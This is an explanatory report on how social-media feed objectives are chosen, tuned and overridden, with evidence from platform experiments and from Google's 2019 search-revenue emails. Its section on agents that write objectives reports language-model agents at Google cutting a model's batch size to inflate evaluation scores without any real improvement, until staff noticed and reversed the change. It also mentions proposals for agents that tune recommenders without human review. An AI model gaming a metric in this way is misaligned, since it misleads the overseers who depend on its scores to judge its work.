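A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared X feeds with users' broader values instead of their opinions of single posts. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024. A browser extension collected each person's algorithmic feed and the feed of accounts they followed. The researchers then scored the posts on 19 values from a standard psychological scale, such as tolerance, tradition and hedonism.

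Posts from followed accounts tended to reflect the user's values, while posts the algorithm was more likely to promote tended to conflict with them. In an article republished by Stuff, three of the researchers write that the algorithm favoured posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and demoted posts about caring for people, being dependable and protecting nature.

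The researchers blame replies, because people mostly liked posts that matched their values but often replied to posts that clashed with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media, but X's formula had given them far more weight than likes. A user who writes one angry reply for every dozen or so likes could therefore get a feed shaped largely by those replies.

This explanation fits X's published weights, but the study was observational, and nobody lowered the weight on replies to see whether the conflict disappeared. The promoted posts were more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers attribute this to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to, although Epstein told 404 Media that X might simply carry more right-wing content.

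Accounts of the study also differ on how it measured users' values. Stanford HAI describes a survey, while the researchers' article refers to values that users expressed in their posts. A survey would be better evidence of a gap between what people say they value and what they see, because people write posts partly for an audience.

### Turning the algorithm off, and on

Audits like these compare posts, but they don't show what happens to people who live with a different feed for months. Academics and Meta, then called Facebook, ran the largest test of that around the 2020 American election, with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The researchers gave some users a chronological feed for three months and left the others with the usual algorithm (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*).

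People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and shifted some of that time to competitors. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that they spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

On Facebook, switching to a chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds but cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half. A chronological feed is also biased toward accounts that post often, since one that posts twenty times a day gets twenty times as many places as one that posts once.

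None of this significantly changed people's political knowledge, their views on issues or their affective polarization (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other). Two companion experiments on Facebook also found no effect on polarization. One removed all reshared posts, and the other cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

Ranking could still have political effects that the experiment missed. The participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, which influenced what those friends saw and passed on. Facebook also made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the comparison group did not have Facebook's ordinary feed throughout. The experiment also removed the algorithm only for people who had already used it for years.

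*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching between chronological and algorithmic feeds in both directions. In the summer of 2023, when X let users choose either feed, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 people to one of them for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. About a quarter of the participants already used the chronological feed, so some people switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had.

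The table gives the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
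| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. If the algorithm's influence lasted only while people used it, switching it off should have moved opinions back by a similar amount.

The last row suggests why it didn't. The algorithm promoted posts by conservatives and political activists, and showed far fewer posts from news organizations (11% of the feed instead of 27%). People who saw the activists' posts began to follow some of the activists, whose posts then also appeared in the chronological feed. When the researchers checked what the newly switched users would have seen on a chronological feed at the end of the study, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common than for people who had never switched.

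If an owner regrets an objective, replacing it may therefore not undo its effects, because the lists of followed accounts that the old objective helped build will continue to influence the new feed.

Only 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed, and people who choose it may respond differently from those who accept the default. The researchers ruled out differences in age, education and similar characteristics as the explanation but could not rule out personality. The change in opinions came mainly from Republicans and independents. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarization.

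The results also don't show that X's owner intended the shift. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different ownership. A formula that rewards engagement could have this effect without anyone intending it.

### Moving hostile posts down and constructive ones up

A chronological feed discards the value model. Researchers can test a more precise change by keeping the platform's ranking but moving one kind of post up or down, which works much like adding a new term to the formula.

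In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed how posts were ranked in participants' X feeds (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). Their browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

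The study ran for ten days with 1,256 people. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own comparison group. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Moving hostile posts down the feed cut people's exposure to them by 91% and made their feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer (95% confidence interval: 0.2 to 4.1 degrees). Adding hostile posts made those feelings 2.5 degrees colder. The effects were opposite and similar in size, which makes it more likely that the posts caused them, although the uncertainty is wide.

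People shown fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the difference had disappeared when they were surveyed after the experiment. The researchers found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. With this sample, they could have missed a small drop in engagement that would matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such effects last and whether they extend beyond X. They held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three entries and added two methods of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, an extension applied one of the five methods, or none, to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people.

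Two methods ranked posts and comments higher if software detected qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning in them, and one of these also ranked insults and moral outrage lower. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted supporters of both parties would value. The last added news from 95 credible sources with varied political leanings.

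On average, the five methods reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it has typically widened in two and a half years in the United States. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. Two methods had significant effects individually: adding news (0.044 SD) and promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones (0.042 SD).

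Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. The increase on X was statistically significant and surprising, since a platform that optimizes for engagement should lose engagement when outsiders rearrange its feed. Stray and colleagues conclude that not every platform has reached the point where it must give up business to benefit society.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. Most of this decline came from the methods that added news and challenged stereotypes. Negative news can be upsetting, and these methods displaced some posts that people may have valued. The method that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarization without significantly worsening people's experiences.

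The polarization result is not very secure by itself. The researchers had planned to examine ten main outcomes, and if a treatment affects none of ten independent measures, there is still a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one will pass the usual 5% test. In the result's favour, all five methods moved polarization in the same direction, and the effect is close in size to what Piccardi and colleagues found. But only 3,739 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension answered the final survey, and 62% of the sample leaned Democratic. The extension also worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones.

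### Inferring value from many signals

These experiments needed a survey or a language model to judge posts. To rank by what users value, a platform would need an estimate for every post, and few users answer surveys. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, the 2021 paper on Twitter by Milli and colleagues, proposed a way to infer value from behaviour without choosing a weight for each action by hand.

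They treat value as something real but hidden, as psychologists treat intelligence. A user either values a tweet (V = 1) or doesn't (V = 0). The recommender should then rank by

P(V = 1 | everything the user did with the tweet)

The method links this hidden quantity to the records through one action, called the anchor, whose meaning the designer assumes. Milli and colleagues chose the "See less often" button, assuming that a user who presses it never values the tweet.

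In a simplified version, suppose users press the button only on tweets they don't value, and are equally likely to press it on any such tweet. Call that likelihood s. Then, for tweets that received some other action b, such as a reply,

P(button | b) = s × P(V = 0 | b)

so

P(V = 0 | b) = P(button | b) / s

Suppose people press the button on 0.1% of all tweets, and the designer assumes that they value half of all tweets. All the presses fall on the other half, so s is 0.2%. If people press it on 0.05% of the tweets they reply to, they don't value 0.05 / 0.2 = 25% of those tweets. If they press it on 0.01% of the tweets they retweet, the figure is 5%. A retweet is therefore better evidence of value than a reply. (These numbers are invented, but the real model, which the team ran on data from millions of Twitter users, put retweets above replies and replies above clicks.)

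The full method drops some of these simplifications. It uses a diagram of which actions depend on which, because a user may have to click on a tweet before replying to it. It can also learn from combinations of actions, so a click followed by a reply can count as different evidence from either action alone. In an ordinary weighted sum, a click adds the same amount whether or not a reply follows.

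The anchor is the model's weak point. If people who reply in anger press the button half as often as others because they are enjoying the argument, s is 0.1% for them and the share of unvalued replies doubles to 50%. Many people may not know that the button exists. The designer no longer sets dozens of weights but still decides what value means by choosing the anchor, and a mistake in that choice affects every estimate. Milli and colleagues assessed the model qualitatively because a rise in engagement could not show whether the model measured value. Their work shows that a platform can build such an objective, but it does not show whether users would be better off with it.

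The best evidence on what such signals do inside companies is the 2024 workshop paper by Cunningham and colleagues. It reports strong evidence that ranking by engagement raises retention, and that platforms can raise retention further by adding quality measures and survey questions about individual items. Ranking changes can also affect how often people report specific experiences, such as harassment, but they seldom change broad attitudes enough for an ordinary test to detect. This is consistent with the small effects in the academic experiments.

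### Letting users write their requests

Since 13 October 2026, a language model has interpreted Facebook users' written requests about what they want in their feeds. According to Meta, recommendations can change within the same session, but the system combines these requests with its existing signals (Trattner, 2026, *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*).

Combining a user's requests with her predicted engagement matters when her later behaviour conflicts with a request. Meta hasn't published how it combines the two, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose a request for fewer disaster videos subtracts 0.02 from each one's score, so a video that would have scored 0.05 scores 0.03. During a flood near her home, the user watches several disaster videos, and her higher predicted engagement raises the video's score before the subtraction to 0.08. After the subtraction it scores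 0.06, more than before she made the request.

Trattner, who studies news recommenders, argues that a request to pause a topic should hold for a stated period, even if the user reads an article about it during that time. He proposes testing whether excluded topics return early and whether "show less" reduces how often a topic appears, compared with a suitable baseline. Mozilla ran this kind of test on YouTube's buttons, but no comparable results exist yet for Facebook's written requests.

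Epstein's colleagues have built a browser extension that reorders feeds by the values people say they hold. Users could tell quite well whether a sample feed matched their values. The researchers warn that such feeds could become echo chambers, and Milli and colleagues' simulated feed suggests the same risk. Written requests could have the same effect if people mostly ask to see less from their opponents.

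### How large and how predictable the effects are

The experiments that changed people's feeds produced these results:

| Change | Duration | Time or engagement | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm removed, Facebook and Instagram (Guess and colleagues) | 3 months | Fell substantially | No significant change |
| Algorithm switched on, X (Gauthier and colleagues) | 7 weeks | Rose by 0.14 SD | No significant change |
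| Hostile posts moved down, X (Piccardi and colleagues) | 7 days | No significant change | Other party rated 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Five new methods, three platforms (Stray and colleagues) | Up to 6 months | Fell by seconds a day on Facebook and Reddit, rose on X | Gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees |

Changing the objective has large effects on what people see. It can remove nine-tenths of hostile posts or more than halve the share of news. Effects on time spent range from substantial to barely detectable, and effects on attitudes are mostly small. The largest political shifts, of 4 to 7 percentage points on X, are in opinions about current events, which are easier to change than party loyalties.

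The effect on the targeted posts is also the easiest to predict. Researchers who set out to reduce hostile posts did so, but predictions about other effects were often wrong. Milli and colleagues expected engagement ranking to make readers happier and less angry, because they reasoned that unhappy users would not return, but readers became both happier and angrier. Stray and colleagues added news to make people better informed, which reduced polarization but did not measurably improve their knowledge.

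All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else on the platforms kept the old ranking, so politicians and publishers had no reason to post differently. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a whole platform adopted their methods, because people who post would then gain from being constructive. That is plausible, but Facebook also expected its 2018 formula to encourage better conversations, and some publishers and parties responded with more divisive posts. Trials like these can show an owner how a new objective will change the feed, but not how people who post for an audience will adapt to it.

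## Is the metric the only control left? Manual overrides and automatic tuning

Piccardi and colleagues changed what people saw on X by moving hostile posts down the feed, without changing X's objective. A platform's own staff can do the same to any post, for every user at once, so the metric is not an owner's only control. People may not fully control the metric either, because companies increasingly let software choose the weights, and some now let it write parts of the objective.

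### Promoting chosen posts

TikTok employees can select a video and push it into For You feeds until it reaches a certain number of views, which the company calls heating. Forbes' *TikTok’s Secret ‘Heating’ Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (January 2023) made the practice public, drawing on internal documents and six current and former employees. According to one document quoted by Deseret News, heated videos accounted for "around 1-2%" of daily views, enough to have a significant effect on TikTok's core metrics.

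TikTok confirmed that some American employees could boost, or "heat", videos to introduce celebrities and new creators and to add variety. Its spokesperson said that staff heated only 0.002% of the videos in For You feeds, according to techyes' *Tiktok heating view boosts creators businesses*. That is compatible with heated videos collecting 1% to 2% of all views if they averaged 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video.

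TikTok's written policy on heating allowed staff to use it to attract influencers or to promote relevant videos that the recommender had missed. Gizmodo reports that some employees broke the policy by promoting their own accounts or those of spouses and friends. One account gained more than 3 million views this way.

In February 2023, Twitter's engineers gave Musk's posts an even stronger push, according to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which relied on interviews and internal documents. Musk's tweet about the Super Bowl had appeared on screens about 9.1 million times, compared with nearly 29 million for President Biden's. Musk's deputies told engineers that they would lose their jobs if they did not fix this, and about 80 people joined the effort. By Monday afternoon, new code boosted Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000 and exempted them from Twitter's quality filters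 and from the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed.

Some users then found a dozen or more of Musk's posts in their feeds. After an uproar, Twitter lowered the factor, but Platformer's sources said a boost remained. *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Musk called the article "bogus" and said Twitter would sue the employee he blamed for it. Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy* reproduces a tweet in which he said six months of his likes and views disproved the story, though he mentioned a brief bug. Six months of figures are weak evidence against a boost that was strongest for about a day.

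Twitter could not have boosted only Musk's posts by changing its weights. A weight applies to an action, such as a reply, no matter who wrote the post, so any change that helped Musk's posts would have helped many other people's too.

### Demoting borderline videos

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples included phony miracle cures and false claims about historic events such as the 9/11 attacks. The policy covered less than 1% of the content on YouTube and began with a very small set of videos in the United States. People could still find these videos through search, and YouTube could still recommend them to a channel's subscribers.

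Nobody can review every upload by hand, so YouTube trained software to imitate human judgements. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* says that outside evaluators rate selected videos using public guidelines. Each video gets up to nine opinions, and doctors or other certified experts judge videos on some topics. Classifiers (models that sort items into categories) learn from these ratings and check hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day.

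By December 2019, YouTube had made more than 30 changes and reported that watch time of these videos had fallen by 70%. It compared four weeks in September and October with January, when the changes began. The figure covers only US viewing from recommendations of channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. If those recommendations had supplied half of all viewing of such videos, total viewing would have fallen by 35%.

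YouTube described no comparison group, so part of the fall may reflect changes in what people uploaded or wanted to watch. It also didn't explain how it identified the videos it counted. If it used the same classifiers that demoted them, both the before and after figures would omit any video the classifiers missed.

The demotion may have hurt YouTube very little. YouTube first tackled salacious and tabloid-style videos in 2015. It says that demoting them raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with placing no limits on them, so the override produced more watch time than the recommender did by itself. By 2021 the borderline policy also had a numerical target, to keep views of borderline videos that came from recommendations below 0.5% of all views.

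### Facebook's boost for news quality

In the days after the American presidential election of November 2020, false claims about it spread widely on Facebook. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that employees proposed relying more on "news ecosystem quality", a secret score for each publisher based on signs of the quality of its journalism. The score normally had little influence on the feed. Zuckerberg agreed to raise its weight, and CNN, NPR and The New York Times became more visible, while hyperpartisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less so. This was a change of weight, but Facebook used it like an override, to promote a particular group of publishers in an emergency.

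Some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Executives said the change had always been temporary, and Facebook confirmed in December that it had reversed the change, according to a New York Times report republished by Deccan Herald.

The size of the boost's effect is uncertain. Media Matters, a progressive watchdog group, found that interactions with CNN's page rose substantially only on 7 November, the day news organizations projected Biden's victory. But a page can appear in more feeds without getting more comments or likes, so this finding doesn't contradict the employees' account.

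Facebook also judged overrides by their effect on its own metrics. Staff had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and demoted those posts. This reduced the amount of objectionable content people saw, but they opened Facebook less often. The company then approved a version that demoted more posts but less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce visits. A spokesman told the Times that Facebook never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, but the company still judged this override much as it would a change of weight.

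### Where overrides work and where they fail

Overrides work well when someone can name the item or define the category. Companies can also apply overrides quickly. Twitter promoted Musk's posts within about a day of his complaint, and Facebook boosted news quality within several days of the election. By contrast, Facebook took about two years and eight months to stop awarding points for angry reactions.

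They are harder to apply on a large scale. TikTok's heating accounted for at most about 2% of views, and YouTube's policy covered less than 1% of content. To extend an override much further, a company needs classifiers, and even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when it is looking for something rare. Suppose 500 of every 100,000 videos are borderline, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the others. The system then demotes 450 borderline videos and 995 acceptable ones, so more than two-thirds of its demotions are mistakes. (These numbers are invented, and neither of YouTube's announcements gave error rates.)

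Overrides can also be inconsistent, because they depend on who has the power to use them and whom they would affect. Facebook built a classifier to demote "hate bait", posts that provoke many hateful comments without breaking the rules. Two people told the Times that Facebook used it only in groups, not on pages, after policy staff found that a wider version would mainly affect right-wing publishers.

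Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, disputed that account. He said the classifier could unfairly punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that people could reduce a page's reach by spamming it with toxic comments. The spamming he described is another weakness, because anyone who learns what triggers a demotion can use it against someone else.

Nor do overrides escape the value model, as Facebook learned when its demotions failed on posts with enormous scores.

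### Searching for weights with live tests

Most posts therefore still depend on the value model, but people don't always set its weights by hand. In one common method, Bayesian optimization, software starts with live tests of a few sets of weights. It uses the results to estimate how untried sets would affect a company metric, and how uncertain each estimate is. It then proposes new sets whose estimates are high, or uncertain enough that the sets might do well, and repeats the process. *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (2024) describes giving each new setting, or batch of settings, its own A/B test. Facebook tuned a ranking system's parameters in a similar way, according to *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017).

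Such a search also needs limits. *PASTO* (2021) reports a test on a social platform with hundreds of millions of daily users. The search adjusted ranking weights to raise watch time, with a soft limit of 2% on any fall in likes or shares. *AgenticRecTune* (2026) gives its language-model agents a permitted range for each setting. *SaFRO* (2026) presents a short-video search system that sets new weights for every request, keeping each weight between a minimum and a maximum.

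Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, describe a complete tuning process at Kuaishou. An experienced engineer often needed several hours to analyse one experiment and choose the next settings. A system built on language models now does this in six steps:

1. It receives a request that states which metric to raise, which guardrails to respect and any technical constraints, and it looks up relevant past experiments.
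2. It writes proposals with specific settings. Other agents grade them for qualities such as correctness and feasibility, and the system discards any that violate critical constraints.
3. The proposal with the highest overall grade goes into a live A/B test.
4. The system scores the result and compares it with the version it had modified and with alternative versions.
5. If the result is promising, it tries nearby settings. If progress has stalled, it looks for a different approach.
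6. It records what happened, including failures, and begins another round unless the gains have levelled off or the budget for experiments has run out.

The score in the fourth step is

U = Σ (weight × adjusted change in a core metric) − λ × Σ (weight × adjusted fall in a guardrail metric)

The system multiplies each change by a confidence between 0 and 1. The number λ sets how heavily a fall in a guardrail metric counts.

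Suppose sales are the core metric, watch time is the guardrail, and both have a weight of 1. Version A raises sales by 4%, with a confidence of 0.75, and lowers watch time by 0.5%, with full confidence. Version B raises sales by 2% and watch time by 0.1%, both with full confidence. A scores 3 − 0.5λ, and B scores 2, because the formula doesn't count guardrail improvements. A wins by 2.5 to 2 if λ is 1, but B wins by 2 to 1.5 if λ is 3. More testing would give better estimates of the changes in sales and watch time, but the company would still have to decide how much watch time it should be willing to lose for an extra sale.

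Adjusting for confidence also makes a harm that is hard to measure count for less than an equally large one that is easy to measure. For example, if the system's confidence in the fall in watch time were only 0.2, the loss would count as 0.1 instead of 0.5.

In a live test on Kuaishou's short-video shopping service, the system raised a measure of sales by 4.829%, and every guardrail metric also improved.

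### Agents that write objectives

A search over weights leaves the form of the objective unchanged, but at YouTube, language-model agents have also rewritten the formula for the reward used to train the ranking model. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents based on Google's Gemini models. One designs and trains new versions of the ranking model, and the other picks the most promising for live tests and ends the tests that go badly.

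To design a reward, the first agent searches YouTube's logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer. It then edits the reward's code and trains a model with the new reward. The agent compares models by checking how well their predictions match a separate outcome, such as whether people watched for a long time. Comparing how accurately each model predicts its own reward would be misleading, because a reward based only on clicks is easier to predict than one that also includes satisfaction. The versions that do best can go on to live tests, which measure the company's main metrics.

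One reward written this way multiplied the existing formula by a new factor that reflects whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. It raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% and a metric for the part of the site where it ran by 0.17%. The agents also found better values for four reward settings in two weeks, after staff had tried for several months without improving both metrics at once. Those changes raised the two metrics by 0.05% and 0.21%, respectively.

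These gains are small, as most gains are on a mature platform. On the YouTube-wide metric, the agents' improvements beat, on average, 64% of the launches that staff had developed in the previous six months.

The agents' instructions rank the metrics to raise by importance and set guardrails, such as letting a certain metric rise by no more than 1%. Staff supply the initial research idea and review the results of the live tests. Wang and colleagues don't name the metrics, so outsiders can't tell whether the new reward gives more weight to satisfaction or to time spent.

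Agents may also find ways to raise a score without improving the recommender. In *RecEvolve*, Pan, Rungta and colleagues (2026) let agents at Google run 41 experiments in about two days on a model that gathers candidates. The largest improvement came from giving more weight in training to examples that were watched longer, much as YouTube's engineers had described in 2016. In a live test, the final model raised a measure of user satisfaction by 3.77%.

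In a separate session, however, the agents cut the batch size, the number of examples the model processed together, from about 8,000 to 1,000. The model had to pick the right item out of each batch, so a random guess became eight times as likely to succeed. Scores rose, although the model was no better at finding what people wanted. Staff noticed and reversed the change.

Kuaishou has given agents a larger share of the work. *AgentX* (2026) reports that over three weeks the agents turned 374 ideas into 10 changes fit to launch, which raised users' time on the app by 0.561%. The agents can alter only approved parameters. Staff review any change that does moderate harm to a guardrail metric and can let it proceed if the benefit is large enough, so the company has to decide how much harm a given benefit is worth.

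Meta (2026) uses an agent to improve the models that rank ads, but not to set the feed's objective. Engineers approve the agent's plans and computing budget before it starts.

| System | What the agents decide | What staff set or approve |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube (Wang and colleagues) | Reward formulas, their settings, and which versions get live tests | Initial idea, ranking of metrics, guardrails, final review |
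| Google (Pan and colleagues) | Changes to the model and its training | Guidance, optional ideas, reversal of faulty changes |
| Kuaishou (*AgentX*) | Ideas, code, and a verdict on each live test | Review of ideas, permitted parameters, guardrails, exceptions |
| Advertising at Meta | Hypotheses, training runs and routine repairs | Plan, computing budget, final approval |

Some researchers want to remove even these approvals. *EvoRec* (2026) proposes agents that improve a recommender's models continuously "without human intervention".

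So far, agents seem better at tuning than at inventing. In *AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026), agents had 12 hours to improve each of six recommendation models. The average improvement was 16.1%, mostly from adjusting settings, changing the training procedure and combining models. Agents did substantially better when given ideas from human experts or recent research. Newer language models may be more inventive. But the researchers chose the metric for every task, so the agents never had to decide what a recommender should achieve.

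### Which choices remain

Besides choosing the metric, platform owners can override rankings manually. Twitter could put Musk's posts in front of millions of people within a day, and YouTube could demote videos that its objective would have recommended. But the overrides whose size is known affected only a small share of what people watched, and Facebook weakened one override because it reduced visits. For most posts and videos, the objective remains the owner's main control over ranking.

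But people no longer always choose the details of that objective. Facebook's staff decided in 2017 that a significant comment was worth 30 points, and Netflix's engineers have revised its proxy rewards by hand, but an agent can now write the reward at YouTube, and software can set the parameters at Kuaishou. The owner then chooses the company metric, the guardrails, and how much of one thing to give up for another, so the term "remaining lever" describes those choices better than it describes the weights.

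Owners who delegate the details may find it harder to notice a mistake. Facebook's employees could argue about whether an angry reaction deserved five points because somebody had written that number down and had to defend it. YouTube's agents run about 100 experiments a week, while staff run between one and ten, so reviewers can't examine each change as closely and rely on the metrics they have chosen to look at. If YouTube had given such agents its 2011 company metric, views, they could have found many more ways to raise it by sending people to the wrong video, and each would have counted as an improvement.

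## Does advertising revenue dictate the objective?

An owner who chooses the company metric still has to pay the bills, and Meta, YouTube, TikTok and X all rely heavily on advertising. Their advertising revenue over any period is

revenue = users × hours per user × advertisements per hour × price per advertisement

The recommender mainly affects the first two terms. If it makes people leave sooner, revenue falls unless one of the other terms rises. The owner may therefore have less choice of objective than the previous cases suggest.

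### Two views of how free an owner is

On one view, the business model determines the objective. A platform funded by advertising earns less when people give it less attention, which leaves it less to spend on creators, engineers and computers. A rival that holds people's attention longer will outgrow it, and investors will sell their shares or replace the chief executive before that happens. Managers don't have to be greedy for this to happen, because those who choose a less lucrative objective soon lose control of it.

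The other view is that many objectives are profitable enough. People may use a better feed for fewer hours a day but for more years, or advertisers may pay more to appear in it. Some owners can also bear losses. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders together hold a majority at its parent company, Alphabet, so other shareholders can't remove them. Musk took Twitter private. YouTube accepted a 20% fall in views in 2012, and Facebook's revenue rose in late 2017 while time spent fell. However, managers expected both changes to help the business eventually, so neither shows an owner choosing to earn less permanently.

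The disagreement is partly between two easily confused claims: that revenue limits the choice by ruling out objectives that cost more than the owner will accept, and that it determines the choice by leaving only one. Suppose a company has ten workable objectives, and its owner will accept up to 3% less revenue than the most profitable one would bring. If four fall within that margin, revenue has ruled out six, but somebody still has to choose among the four. Revenue determines the choice only if the margin is close to zero and the company knows which objective earns the most.

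### Google's dispute over counting searches

The best-documented argument of this kind took place at Google Search, which ranks web pages rather than posts but judges changes by similar metrics. Staff emails from 2019 became public in 2023 during the US government's antitrust case against Google.

In early February 2019, finance staff asked the search team to raise its target for daily desktop users in the United States and Germany by 3 to 4 million, to match the assumptions behind other teams' quotas. The increase was about 0.2% of the company's headline target of 1.85 billion. Shashi Thakur, a senior search engineer, objected in an email thread with Ben Gomes, who ran search. "There is no lever I have that lets me fine tune dau," he wrote, meaning daily active users, in the thread, which was released in 2023. He argued that the advertising team could adjust a model to deliver a revenue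 figure, but search could only improve the product and optimize for things that correlated with daily use.

Nick Fox, the head of product for search, compared Google to a factory whose revenue is price times quantity. The advertising team worked systematically on price, and it thought the search team did too little about quantity, the number of searches. Fox said the advertising team's approach had produced strong revenue growth and two and a half screens of advertisements on phones. His instinct was that search should keep its own approach.

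Google was considering a goal of increasing commercial queries by 2% that year. Thakur explained the difficulty by comparing search to a shopping mall, where each shop is a task, each product someone looks at is a query, and each purchase is a click on an advertisement. If people find what they want quickly, they look at fewer products on each visit, although they may come back more often. The version of the goal that Google planned to publish to its staff left out the growth figure because a colleague feared a leak would raise investors' expectations.

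On 5 February the advertising executives declared a "code yellow", Google's term for an urgent problem, over search revenue. They blamed slow query growth, late launches of new advertising products and weak demand from some advertisers in an announcement that Darin Fisher of the Chrome browser team forwarded to Gomes. The emergency would end once revenue had met its forecast for at least a week and the launches were on track. They also wrote that Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue.

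Gomes replied to his colleagues that search was getting "too close to the money" and that he feared "growth is all we are thinking about". He had written the previous November, in another email released in 2023, that growth was right but had to benefit users first, or Google would damage its long-term prospects.

The code yellow ended in mid-March, according to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023). Prabhakar Raghavan, then the head of advertising, told Gomes that "heroic" work on revenue per thousand searches had solved the immediate problem, but that search would need "drastic steps" to increase queries. In a draft reply that he believed he never sent, Gomes wrote that Google could easily increase queries for a while in ways that harmed users, according to the trial transcript from The Capitol Forum (2023). In court, he gave the example of turning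 off spelling correction, which he said he would never do.

He also thought that judging launches by the number of queries would have "a subtly bad effect" even if everyone agreed to avoid such tricks. If a change helps users find an answer on their first search, they make fewer queries, so the change looks like a failure. Similarly, judging YouTube's recommender by views favoured one that took users five clicks to find a boxing match.

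The two sides eventually agreed on another metric, "semantic user needs", which counts a group of similar queries as one. Someone who searches for "costume" and then "Halloween costume" makes two queries but has one need. The count doesn't fall if better results save her the second search, and it rises if she also uses Google to find a restaurant. The change may not have cost Google much. The government's lawyer cited an internal presentation to suggest that needs requiring only one or two queries accounted for 78% of revenue, though Gomes could not confirm the figure.

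By late April, the slides for Google's *2019 Commercial OKR* (2019) listed "Revenue is a motivator, not a decider" among the guiding principles. A week later, according to emails released as Dischler (2023), Google's advertising team wanted to reverse a change to Chrome's address bar that had reduced searches since it was made seven months earlier. Everyone agreed that reversing it would be worse for users. Jerry Dischler, an advertising executive, wrote that sales staff were about to miss their quota for the second quarter in a row, and that Google would be "punished pretty badly in the market" if it fell short of investors' expectations again.

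Anil Sabharwal, who led the Chrome team, offered other changes that would increase searches and help users. Fox thought reversing the original change would make little difference to Chrome users and that damage to the team's morale was the bigger issue. Dischler asked whether Chrome could also make quick tweaks, such as adding space around the search box. Sabharwal conceded that if he had known the original change would reduce searches, his team would probably have delayed it until they had other changes to offset the loss. In that case, revenue would have affected which improvements users got, and when, without any request from advertisers.

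Where's Your Ed At's *In Response To Google*, by a critic of the company, cites the emails as evidence that revenue pressure drove decisions about search. In Search Engine Land's *Google Ads, Search and Chrome bosses discussed to boost ad revenue*, a Google spokesperson replied that an auction sets advertising prices and that the company constantly improves its advertisements for users and advertisers. That doesn't answer the criticism about query targets. Gomes answered it more directly in court, saying that paying for advertisements never affects a page's ranking, and that the advertising team also wanted users for the long run, so "there's no difference in what our incentives are".

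He testified more than four years later, in a case against his own employer, and played down a dispute that his emails describe as serious. But his testimony is consistent with much of the emails. Both teams wanted Google to make money, but they disagreed about when and about which metric to focus on to do it.

### Revenue this quarter and revenue over two years

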